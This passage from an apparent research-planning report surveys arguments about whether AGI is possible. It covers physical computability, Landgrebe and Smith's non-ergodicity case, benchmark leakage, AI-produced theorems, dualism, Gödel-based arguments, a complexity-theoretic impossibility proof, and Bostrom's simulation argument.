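Any proof would depend on a theory of physics and might fail for the next one. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) treats the thesis as a separate claim for each physical theory, true for some and perhaps false for others. Nobody has yet derived from the laws of physics a version of Deutsch's principle that guarantees efficient simulation. According to *Quantized*, this is partly because nobody knows how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity.

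Mathematicians have found some possible exceptions. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions can produce behaviour that no computer can calculate, even from starting conditions that a computer can calculate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature. István Németi and his colleagues have described a hypothetical computer that would use gravity's slowing of time to answer questions that no Turing machine can. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) adds the case of a quantum system of many particles, where no general method can work out the phases (the equivalents of ice, water and steam). It concludes that nobody knows which version of the physical thesis is correct, if any. *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) likewise treats Penrose's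 claim that the universe is partly uncomputable as an open empirical hypothesis.

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) goes further, arguing that physical reality must contain something that no algorithm can reproduce, because any formal theory of it leaves some truths unprovable. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that unprovable truths limit what people can know, not what the universe can compute. This reply seems right, since a computer can run a program one step at a time even if nobody can prove what the program will do. To show that computers cannot reproduce physics, someone would have to find a physical process that solves a problem no Turing machine can solve, and nobody has found one.

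The exceptions matter for AGI only if brains depend on something like them to do intellectual work. Deutsch says that he and most researchers in quantum computation find this implausible. An ordinary computer could very likely, in principle, simulate a brain as closely as anyone would need, though this has not been proved.

However, a simulation that is possible in principle may need far more computation than anyone could carry out. On an ordinary computer, an exact description of 300 particles that each have two states may take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody would try to copy a brain this way, and Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour, which a simulation that left out most of the physics might well produce. But universality guarantees success only for the detailed simulation that nobody could run,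 so anyone who proposes a less detailed one has to show separately that it would still think.

Deutsch's own essay shows that the argument is little help in predicting when AGI will be built. Although he was certain that AGI was possible, he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in sixty years, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He thought the field lacked a philosophical account of how people create new explanations, and that a single idea might be enough. His judgement of the field now looks wrong, but it was consistent with his argument. Universality supports the 99% probability that both planners gave to AGI being possible, but it does not help settle their disagreement about whether an affordable effort would succeed by 2036.

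### Can people obtain a model of the mind?

Two physicalists, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), defend their 2022 book's thesis that AGI is mathematically impossible in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They call themselves strict materialists. They reason that computers run algorithms, algorithms carry out mathematical models, and no amount of computing power can make up for a model that nobody can construct.

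They think nobody can adequately model a person, because people are complex systems. By their definition, a complex system evolves, has parts that affect one another, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. They argue that mathematics can describe such a system only partially and for limited purposes, whereas intelligence depends on the behaviour of the whole system.

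The formal part of their case concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all the cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across all players, the average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But someone who keeps playing will win about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor for a single round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with £100, the typical player has about 50p after a hundred rounds, but a few enormous winners raise the average to about £13,000.

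Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning. Developers train a system by reducing its errors on a set of examples, and expect it to do well on new cases. This expectation has a mathematical basis if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing, so Landgrebe and Smith think the new cases never come from the same distribution, and that good results in training therefore guarantee nothing about the future.

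Landgrebe and Smith use the same point against a well-known theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes. They object that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, and that it applies only to a fixed function, whereas there may be no fixed function from situations to intelligent responses. They are right that the theorem cannot prove that AGI is achievable.

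But the lack of a guarantee does not show that something is impossible. In the gamble, for example, anyone who knows the rules can calculate both averages and act on them. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round will typically gain about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, which they say lack its regularity. Their case then depends on the claim that nobody can find enough regularity in human behaviour to imitate it, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish.

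People also have to learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to new situations without any preparation, and say that the human brain can do this. On their own account, though, the brain is a physical system that evolution produced without a mathematical model, so they need a further reason to think that the lack of a model must prevent people from producing intelligence by training.

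### Three objections to Deutsch

Landgrebe and Smith also have three objections to the argument from universality. The first is that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that modern physics does not support it, because its models are very incomplete and mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. They are right that the principle is a conjecture, but this adds little to their case, because they do not claim that the behaviour of a complex system would be uncomputable if someone knew the equations and the starting conditions.

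Their more important objection is that nobody could know those things for a brain. A quantum simulation would need the exact state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, an expression for how they all affect one another, and the same information about the environment the brain exchanges energy with. This is a good reason to expect no one will ever copy a brain particle by particle, but it does not rule out a coarser emulation of the kind Chalmers describes, or a machine that achieves the same abilities in another way.

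Finally, they argue that even a perfect simulation of a brain would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process and could not predict an open environment. That standard is too high, since a human plant pathologist cannot predict everything that will happen in a field either. A simulated pathologist with the same evidence would only have to respond as well as a real one.

They concede that simulation in principle is compatible with their claim that people will never obtain the models in practice. In terms of the four senses of "possible", they argue that AGI is technically impossible, but not that it is physically impossible. Their argument is about what people can find out, although the word "impossible" makes it sound like a claim about the laws of nature or of mathematics.

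### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, made much the same complaint about their book. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) argues that they show at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics. He points out that they say complex systems do not suit any "known" type of model and that nobody can model the nervous system with any "existing" form of mathematics, which leaves room for mathematics not yet invented.

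Rapaport contrasts this with the halting problem, the task of deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Turing proved that no Turing machine can do this, and no future discovery will change that. Landgrebe and Smith cite the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but offer no such proof of their own. They say that modelling complex systems would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that leading scientists have ruled out such an advance. Rapaport answers that people before calculus could not have imagined it either. He also notes that a textbook they rely on describes complex systems as algorithmic.

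His other reply is that AGI may not require a model of the brain. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its internal workings, from simulating it, which in his usage means only producing the same outputs from the same inputs. Many AI researchers want only simulation. There is also no standard brain to copy, since people differ, and a machine would only have to fall within the human range. People sometimes misread emergencies and miss puns, so a machine that sometimes did the same could still be AGI.

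An incomplete model isn't always a defect, either. Someone flying a hot-air balloon does better with a few facts about pressure and temperature than with the position of every atom of gas, because most of the extra information would get in the way. Rapaport thinks any agent with limited time and memory has to leave things out. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who overlooks rockets and argues that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough.

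This is a convincing defence of the claim that AGI is possible in principle. It is much less useful to the crop-disease fund, because AGI could be possible in principle and still not arrive by 2036 if the mathematics people have by then makes it practically impossible to build. Rapaport shows only that nobody has ruled out a partial model being good enough. In 2023 he thought that language models such as ChatGPT only appeared to understand, and that AGI would probably need other methods as well. To judge whether the fund should worry about AGI in the next ten years, its directors need evidence of what machines can do.

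### Leaked answers

Landgrebe and Smith also attack the usual evidence, which is AI systems' scores on standard tests called benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems, and in particular a smaller version checked by people. Leading systems scored nearly 80% on the smaller version, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting scores on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because the problems and answers were on the public internet.

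A newer version used private code to prevent this. When it was released in 2025, models scored about 23% on it, while similar models were scoring above 70% on the old version. Landgrebe and Smith say that part of the gap arose because the new problems were longer and harder. The faults OpenAI found also count partly against their conclusion, because some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which would have made scores too low.

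Researchers have found similar weaknesses in other tests of AI models. In some multiple-choice tests, commercial models could guess the wording of wrong answers that the researchers had hidden, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the tests before. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method reliably detects this kind of prior exposure in all circumstances. When one model marks another's work, it tends to give longer answers higher marks. Some companies privately tried many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. These findings fit Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

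Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that bad tests prove their thesis, because a test that fails to establish an ability does not show that the ability is absent. They write that models continue to make more modest progress on tests designed to prevent leaks, and they accept that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. But they predict that properly renewed tests will show that machines cannot become intelligent, because machines cannot cope with sequences of text that were not in their training data.

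### New theorems

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this prediction because nobody has the answers, so a developer cannot leak them. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. The first was that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow essentially as the square of the list's length. The second was that the time needed to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network must grow essentially as the cube of the number of points. The new methods lower the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. The practical saving is tiny, but many other results had relied on the assumptions. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and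 strengthened.

Blind search is also an unlikely explanation for a second example. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, that if a transformation built from polynomials passes a certain test at every point, then another such transformation can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

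There are now too many such results to treat them as isolated successes. According to Retraction Watch, in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every step. For those papers, a reader only has to check that the theorem in the code is the one the paper is about, and does not have to trust the model or a judge who might prefer long answers.

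The models were trained on a great deal of mathematics and may have combined published methods. Human mathematicians do this too, and learning a method is different from memorising an answer. These results show that machines can produce correct and important work that was not in their training data, so Landgrebe and Smith's prediction has failed if it covers all new sequences of text.

They could still defend a narrower version of it. Mathematics is close to what they call a logic system, with explicit rules and terms that keep their meaning. A proof is right or wrong, and a machine that can check its own attempts can easily make thousands of them. OpenAI's model also left unsolved most of the problems it received, which numbered about 4,000 according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show some ability to work out goals in unfamiliar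 settings, but those settings are small artificial worlds in which the player can try things and quickly see what happens.

Crop disease differs from mathematics because the evidence is incomplete, the pathogen evolves, and farmers change what they plant in response to advice. A pathologist may have to wait a whole season to find out whether a recommendation worked, and may never learn what would have happened without it. The mathematical results do not show that a machine can work well for years under such conditions, but they make it more likely that machines will soon be able to do the parts of the job that someone can check quickly, such as statistical analysis.

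The fund could test the rest directly by giving an AI system the early records of outbreaks that began after the system's training ended and asking what the growers should do. It could then compare the answers with those of experienced pathologists and with what happened later. This would meet Landgrebe and Smith's demand for fresh data from a changing environment, and it would help the directors decide more than another argument about whether the brain is a computer would.

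## Do arguments from the soul, from logic or from computational complexity rule AGI out?

The arguments from physicalism will not persuade anyone who thinks, as the French philosopher René Descartes did, that the mind is more than physical. In Part Five of *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes proposed two tests for telling a person from a machine built to look and behave like one.

One test was conversation. Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, for instance by asking what people wanted when they touched it in one place and crying out in pain when they touched it in another. But he thought it could never arrange its words to suit whatever anyone said to it, as "men of the lowest grade of intellect can do". The other test was versatility. Descartes thought a machine might do many things better than people but would fail at others, because it would need a particular arrangement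 of parts for each action, whereas reason is "an universal instrument" that works on every occasion.

In the translation excerpted in *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge*, Descartes calls a versatile machine "morally impossible", which meant impossible for all practical purposes. In the terms used earlier, he was denying that it was technically possible, not claiming that it would be a contradiction.

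Descartes was thinking of clockwork, and his argument assumes that a machine needs a separate mechanism for each action. Turing showed in 1936 that a single "universal" machine can do the work of any other Turing machine, given the right instructions. Today's language models reply suitably to most of what people type, on almost any subject, so they pass Descartes's conversation test about as well as he could have asked. No machine can yet handle every circumstance of life, but AGI only has to cover intellectual work.

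### Souls for machines

Descartes concluded that people have souls by reasoning from what machines could not do. The theological objection to thinking machines starts instead from the soul. As Turing stated it, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given souls to people but not to animals or machines, so no machine can think.

Turing accepted none of this, but he answered it in theological terms. He thought the objection put a limit on God's power, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant with a good enough brain, and the same should hold for a machine. Engineers who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do. They would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". This defeats the claim that a machine could not have a soul, though a believer could still say that God will choose not to give it one.

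William Dembski rejects AGI more recently in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. Dembski is best known for defending intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer. He repeats Descartes' point about versatility. Engineers could combine a chess program with programs for two other games, he says, but this would not show them how to make a machine that can learn any game. Like Bach, he objects that machines need far more examples than people. A child who heard 200 words a minute without ever sleeping would have heard about a billion by the age of ten, whereas GPT-4's developers trained it on hundreds of billions. This shows that machines learn inefficiently, but developers can make up for that with enough data and money.

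Dembski's main argument concerns what he calls the oracle problem. In computer science, an oracle is an outside source of information that an algorithm can consult. Dembski thinks people are the oracles for language models, because researchers have found that models get worse and worse when they learn from their own output. He suggests that people, in turn, may receive ideas from beyond the physical world, much as a radio plays a symphony that it did not compose. As an example, he cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had struggled with a problem for weeks before the key idea came to him as he stepped on to an omnibus.

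Poincaré's story shows that he didn't know how he got the idea, which we would also expect if his brain had kept working without his noticing. The decline of models that learn from their own output is a better argument, but the decline depends on nobody checking the output. Dembski himself describes AlphaZero, a program that became extremely good at chess by playing millions of games against itself. He objects, correctly, that chess has clear rules for who has won. But this suggests that a machine needs some way to find out when it is wrong, and experiments can provide that as well as people can.

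He also argues that a neural network can't produce anything fundamentally new, because its outputs all lie in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. But people draw new things on paper, which has only two dimensions. The new theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 also count directly against his claim.

### Why dualism leaves the question open

Dualism comes in two main forms. Property dualists think that the brain is physical but has some non-physical properties, such as conscious experience. Substance dualists think that each person has a soul distinct from the body.

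Chalmers, who expected human-level AI within centuries if nothing prevented it, is a property dualist. He thinks consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, but that laws of nature connect it to how a system is organised. On his view, a machine organised like a human brain would be conscious, whatever it was made of. His case for AI doesn't depend on this claim, because he measures intelligence by behaviour.

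*The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Brian Cutter, argues that even substance dualists should take the idea of machines with souls seriously. Cutter defines AGI purely by its behaviour and how its internal parts work together. He thinks that if people have souls and someone builds AGI, one's credence that some AI systems will have souls should be at least middling, meaning above about 0.25, but he doubts that it should be much higher than middling.

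One of his arguments supposes that people met aliens made of green goo who had languages, art and governments, and whose nervous systems handled information in roughly the way human ones do. A substance dualist should not dismiss the idea that these aliens have souls. An AGI would resemble people in the same respects, so anyone who accepts that the aliens have souls but rules them out for the machine has to find a relevant difference. The machine's material can't be that difference, because the aliens are also made of something unfamiliar. The fact that people designed the machine isn't enough either, because a human embryo that scientists assembled molecule by molecule would very plausibly have a soul like any other.

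Cutter's other argument is that souls may join whatever bodies are fit for them. A human body gives a soul detailed information about its surroundings, a memory and many ways to act, while a rock gives it almost nothing. A machine that worked like a human body and brain would be just as fit. Cutter admits that this is speculative, and that ordinary computers may be too predictable to suit a soul with free will.

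He assumes that someone will build AGI, so his arguments aren't evidence that anyone will. But they make it harder to argue from dualism that AGI is impossible. A dualist who wants to rule AGI out has to show both that the soul contributes something to intellectual work that no physical process could replace and that no machine will have a soul.

The first of these claims requires the soul to change what the brain does. On this view, called interactionism, someone who knew every physical fact about a brain and all the laws of physics would sometimes wrongly predict what its neurons would do next. Cutter points out that nobody has found neurons deviating from physics in this way. People who believe that neurons do deviate usually infer it from a belief in souls or in minds that physics can't explain.

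He also suggests testing machines for souls by starting two identical computers in the same state, giving them the same inputs and checking whether their outputs differ. Suppose researchers begin with a credence of 0.5 that the machines have souls, and expect different outputs half the time if they do and never if they don't. Identical outputs would lower their credence to one third, and different outputs would raise it to 1. But engineers would first suspect a hardware fault, so a difference should raise it much less. If computers that run exactly as physics predicts can do a scientist's work, that work does not require a soul that interferes with physics, whether or not scientists have one.

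### Doing the work and understanding it

Dembski also relies on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a vast book of rules. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, and the person looks up which symbols to send back. The replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle argues that the person still doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either.

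A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the person inside does not. Whoever is right, the room gives the same answers. Searle has to suppose that the rules work perfectly, since otherwise there would be no puzzle about whether anything in the room understands Chinese. The thought experiment therefore can't show that a machine will fail at intellectual work.

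Dembski has his own version, in which people all over the world open and close their doors in a pattern that carries out an algorithm. He finds it absurd that the doors could together experience drinking wine with a loved one. It does sound absurd, but his argument is about consciousness, as was a similar one that Gottfried Leibniz made in 1714 about walking through a giant mill and finding only moving parts.

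Whether AGI would be conscious matters a great deal for how people should treat it, and the question could justify research of its own. It makes almost no difference to the crop-disease fund, which needs only correct diagnoses.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

An argument from logic does concern performance. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts sceptics of language models by the obstacle they see. Some think human-level language is not a matter of computation, or that no computer could produce it. Others think a computer could produce it in principle, but that the work would take far too long, that a language model could not represent what is needed, or that it could not learn this from a realistic amount of data. Guerzhoy puts Penrose among those who think no ordinary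 computer could produce human-level language.

Penrose's argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. For any such system that can handle basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, G, that is true exactly if the system cannot prove it. If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, and so prove the opposite of G. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its opposite, so it cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

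The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows that minds are not machines, and Penrose developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. In outline it goes like this:

1. Suppose that some computer program can prove everything that a human mathematician can, and nothing else.
2. By Gödel's theorem, the program cannot prove its own statement G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
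4. So the mathematician can do something that the program cannot, and no such program exists.

The standard reply is that the mathematician may not be able to see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the program is consistent, then G is true, and the program can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the program is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and there is no good reason to think that people can establish theirs. A program that matched a person's whole mathematical ability would be enormously complicated, and nobody has seen one. People are poor judges of consistency even with short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a handful of basic laws that he took to be purely logical, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led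 to a contradiction.

Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that what they accept after careful checking can be trusted. Even if that is true, mathematicians would still have to recognise that a particular program matched their own corrected judgement. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument shows at most that if people are machines of this kind, they can't know which machines they are. Turing had observed in 1950 that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines.

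Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, it would matter little for AGI because, as Chalmers replied to Penrose, an AI does not have to be an ordinary computer. It is also hard to think of a job in plant pathology that requires recognising that the Gödel sentence G is true.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the newest of these arguments in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is computation and that AGI is possible in principle, but claim to have proved that nobody can create it in practice by training a machine on human behaviour. They were responding to companies that call AGI inevitable, and they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

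They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. The engineer can collect examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. The task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that responds to new situations as a person might, slightly more often than chance would allow:

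Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is the program's response to a situation s, B_s is the set of responses that a person might give, and B is the set of all possible responses. If there are ten possible responses and a person might give two of them, a program that guessed at random would succeed 20% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to do a little better. The margin ε(n) may shrink, but not too quickly, as n, the length of the situation's description, increases. Dr Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success is more than negligible.

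The proof connects this task to another one, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can predict them noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which is true. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable if a widely held assumption of computer science is correct. Roughly, this means that the time needed to solve it quickly becomes impractical as the strings get longer.

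Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that a fast method exists for Dr Ingenia's task. Someone could give it the labelled strings as if they were examples of human behaviour, test the program it produces on fresh strings, and keep the best program after several attempts. If that program clearly beat chance, some short program could predict the labels, and if it didn't, almost certainly none could. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so no such method exists. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only until someone tests it properly.

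Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is treating the strings as human behaviour. The proof requires a method that works on examples from any process a computer can run quickly, but Dr Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour very well but be useless on Hirahara's strings, and so not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that every fast method fails on some set of examples, but to rule out AGI by learning, they would have to show that every one fails on the examples people actually produce.

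Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit. For instance, most chess moves that a program could print are illegal, and people hardly ever play them. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no machine can learn to sort the photographs in the ImageNet collection by what they depict, which a neural network learned to do in 2012. The proof would even show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

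The proof by van Rooij and colleagues does not establish a minimum difficulty for real engineering. They say that their idealised conditions make Dr Ingenia's job easier than real engineering, so the real job must be at least as hard. Perfect data does make the job easier, but requiring a method to cope with any examples at all makes it harder, perhaps enormously so.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn to behave like people, and he allows that somebody may repair the proof. That person would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. They could instead try to use a small part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For example, people can encrypt messages, and a machine that never saw the key could not learn to predict the results. But nobody would conclude from this failure that a machine was not AGI.

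Even if the proof were repaired, it would not rule AGI out, for two reasons. First, intractability describes how quickly the required computation grows as situations become more complicated, not how much is needed for situations of the size that people deal with. Second, Dr Ingenia has to build a machine that imitates people, whereas AGI only has to do their work. If a machine diagnosed crop diseases correctly by a method no human would use, a psychologist might call it a decoy, but a farmer could still rely on its diagnoses.

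In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds a more general argument for physicalists. If no physical process could produce human-level language in a feasible amount of time, then either people appeared on Earth by an almost unbelievable stroke of luck or the usual assumptions about hard problems are wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence itself is intractable to produce. It doesn't quite answer van Rooij and colleagues, since evolution did not work from examples of human behaviour and had billions of years.

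### How much doubt is left?

Planners who want to allow for the possibility that physicalism is false could start from what philosophers think. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 52% of respondents accepted or leaned towards physicalism, about 32% accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, and the rest gave other answers. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 took part. The magazine Phi/AI contrasts the 52% with the 81% of Americans who believe in something spiritual beyond the natural world. It recommends that people making important decisions about AI work out how their conclusions would change under other views of reality.

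These arguments only slightly lower the probability that AGI is possible. A planner who uses the survey as a rough guide might put the chance that physicalism is false at 48%. If the planner also gives a 10% chance that, if physicalism is false, intellectual work needs a soul that no machine can have, the chance that AGI is impossible for this reason is just under 5%. The 10% is probably too high, because machines keep doing things that people once thought needed a soul, including holding a conversation, which was Descartes's test. The argument from Gödel's theorem adds very little to the chance that AGI is impossible. A credence of between 1% and 5% that AGI is impossible in principle seems reasonable.

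Going from 1% to 5% would lower the confident planner's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 76% to 73% and leave the doubtful planner's at about 9%.

Arguments about learning belong at a different step, whether an affordable effort would succeed in time. So do Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about modelling the mind. Bui (2025) raises another doubt of this kind in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, arguing that current neural networks lack the structure intelligence requires, however large they become. If Bui is right, developers will need a new design, which might take them well past 2036. Suppose that both planners, having already moved to 5%, decide they had overlooked a one-in-ten chance that such a barrier will prevent every affordable effort from succeeding before then. Their estimates would fall to about 66% and 8%. This would change the confident planner's estimate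 more than any argument about souls, but the two estimates would still be far apart.

Even someone certain that AGI is impossible would have a reason to consider the fund's plan to collect data for machines. Dembski describes how Tesla's engineers tried repeatedly to get a car to drive itself along a difficult road in Los Angeles, and finally had lane markings painted on the road. He worries that engineers will increasingly rebuild the world to suit machines that can't cope with it as it is, creating what a colleague calls a "virtual railroad". Samples and records in a form that machines can use would be a virtual railroad for plant pathology, and a system well short of AGI might be able to use them.

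## If we may be living in a simulation, should research plans change?

If computers can do everything that brains do, some future civilisation could use them to simulate people who believe their world is real, and we may be such people. Nick Bostrom developed this idea into an argument about probability, known as the simulation argument. It matters for research plans because many benefits of preparing for AGI are decades or centuries away, and a simulated world might not last that long.

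### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considers civilisations that reach a "posthuman" stage, meaning that they have acquired most of the technology that the laws of physics and their supplies of material and energy allow. Such a civilisation could run "ancestor simulations", which reproduce the mental lives of its forebears in detail. He argues that at least one of three claims is true:

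1. Almost no civilisation at our level reaches the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs many ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The simulation hypothesis is that we live in a simulation, and it is almost certainly true if the last claim is true. A person can accept the argument but reject the hypothesis by accepting one of the other two claims.

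Bostrom assumes substrate independence, the premise from the philosophy of mind that mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. He needs only a weak version, in which a computer would be conscious if it copied the computations of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses (the junctions between nerve cells). He doesn't need to assume that everything that behaves like a person is conscious.

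The argument also depends on how much computing power a posthuman civilisation would have. Bostrom cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. If about 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years each, all human mental life so far amounts to between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs that engineers already understand, could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, so it could run all of human history in about a millionth of a second. Simulating the surroundings would take little extra computing power, because the simulators would only have to fill in what the people inside might notice. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* argues that no algorithm can reproduce all of physics, and concludes that our universe is definitely not a simulation. That conclusion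 would not follow even if the premise were right, because Bostrom's simulators don't need to reproduce all of physics.

The fraction of people with human-like experiences who live in simulations is

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running ancestor simulations, and N_I is the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The 1 stands for each civilisation's original history. Suppose one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations. That gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 simulated histories for every original one, so f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. If only one posthuman civilisation in ten million is interested, f_sim falls to about 1%. Because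 N_I could be enormous, f_sim is close to 1 unless one of the other two fractions is tiny.

To get from this fraction to a credence, Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle. If 30% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects, someone who has not been tested should have a 30% credence that they carry it. Similarly, people who cannot tell whether they are simulated should have a credence that they are equal to the fraction of people like them who are simulated.

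In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing credence roughly equally among the three alternatives. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis only a "substantial probability" and declines to put a number on it. David Chalmers has put the probability at 25% or more.

### What simulations have to do with AGI

A simulated person who thinks as well as a real one counts as AGI on the broad definition, so anyone who can run ancestor simulations already has AGI. If the simulation hypothesis is true, we are examples of AGI that somebody has built. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) makes the link between simulations and AI explicit by restating Bostrom's first alternative as extinction before "the creation of a powerful AI capable of creating detailed simulations".

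If we are living in a simulation, then AGI is possible, at least in the simulators' world, but we might still not build it in ours, because the simulators could stop or alter our world. Bostrom noted that simulating even one posthuman civilisation might take too much computing power, in which case the simulators should be expected to end our world just before we become posthuman. In his 2025 FAQ he adds that they might step in to keep a simulated civilisation from using too much computing power. AGI could prompt either response, because it would need a great deal of computing power and would probably speed up the development of other technologies.

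*Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, a mailing-list reply to the economist Robin Hanson, points out that if our descendants are simulating us, humanity must have survived long enough to do so. If we are not in a simulation, we have no such assurance, and human history might end soon. Being in a simulation would therefore make the original human race look safer, but our own world less safe.

### Hanson and Tomasik on the distant future

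Hanson was the first to draw practical advice from Bostrom's idea, working from an early draft. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) reasons that people should weigh each kind of world they might live in by its probability, so even a modest chance of living in a simulation should affect their decisions a little. He imagines a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, planned to last one night. A simulated guest who knew this would have little reason to save for a retirement that will never come, or to help the poor in Ethiopia, since the simulation doesn't include Ethiopia. Real people know nothing so specific, but if most simulations stop before the end of human history, our world is more likely to end soon than it would otherwise be. Hanson concludes that people should care less about the future of humanity and live more for today.

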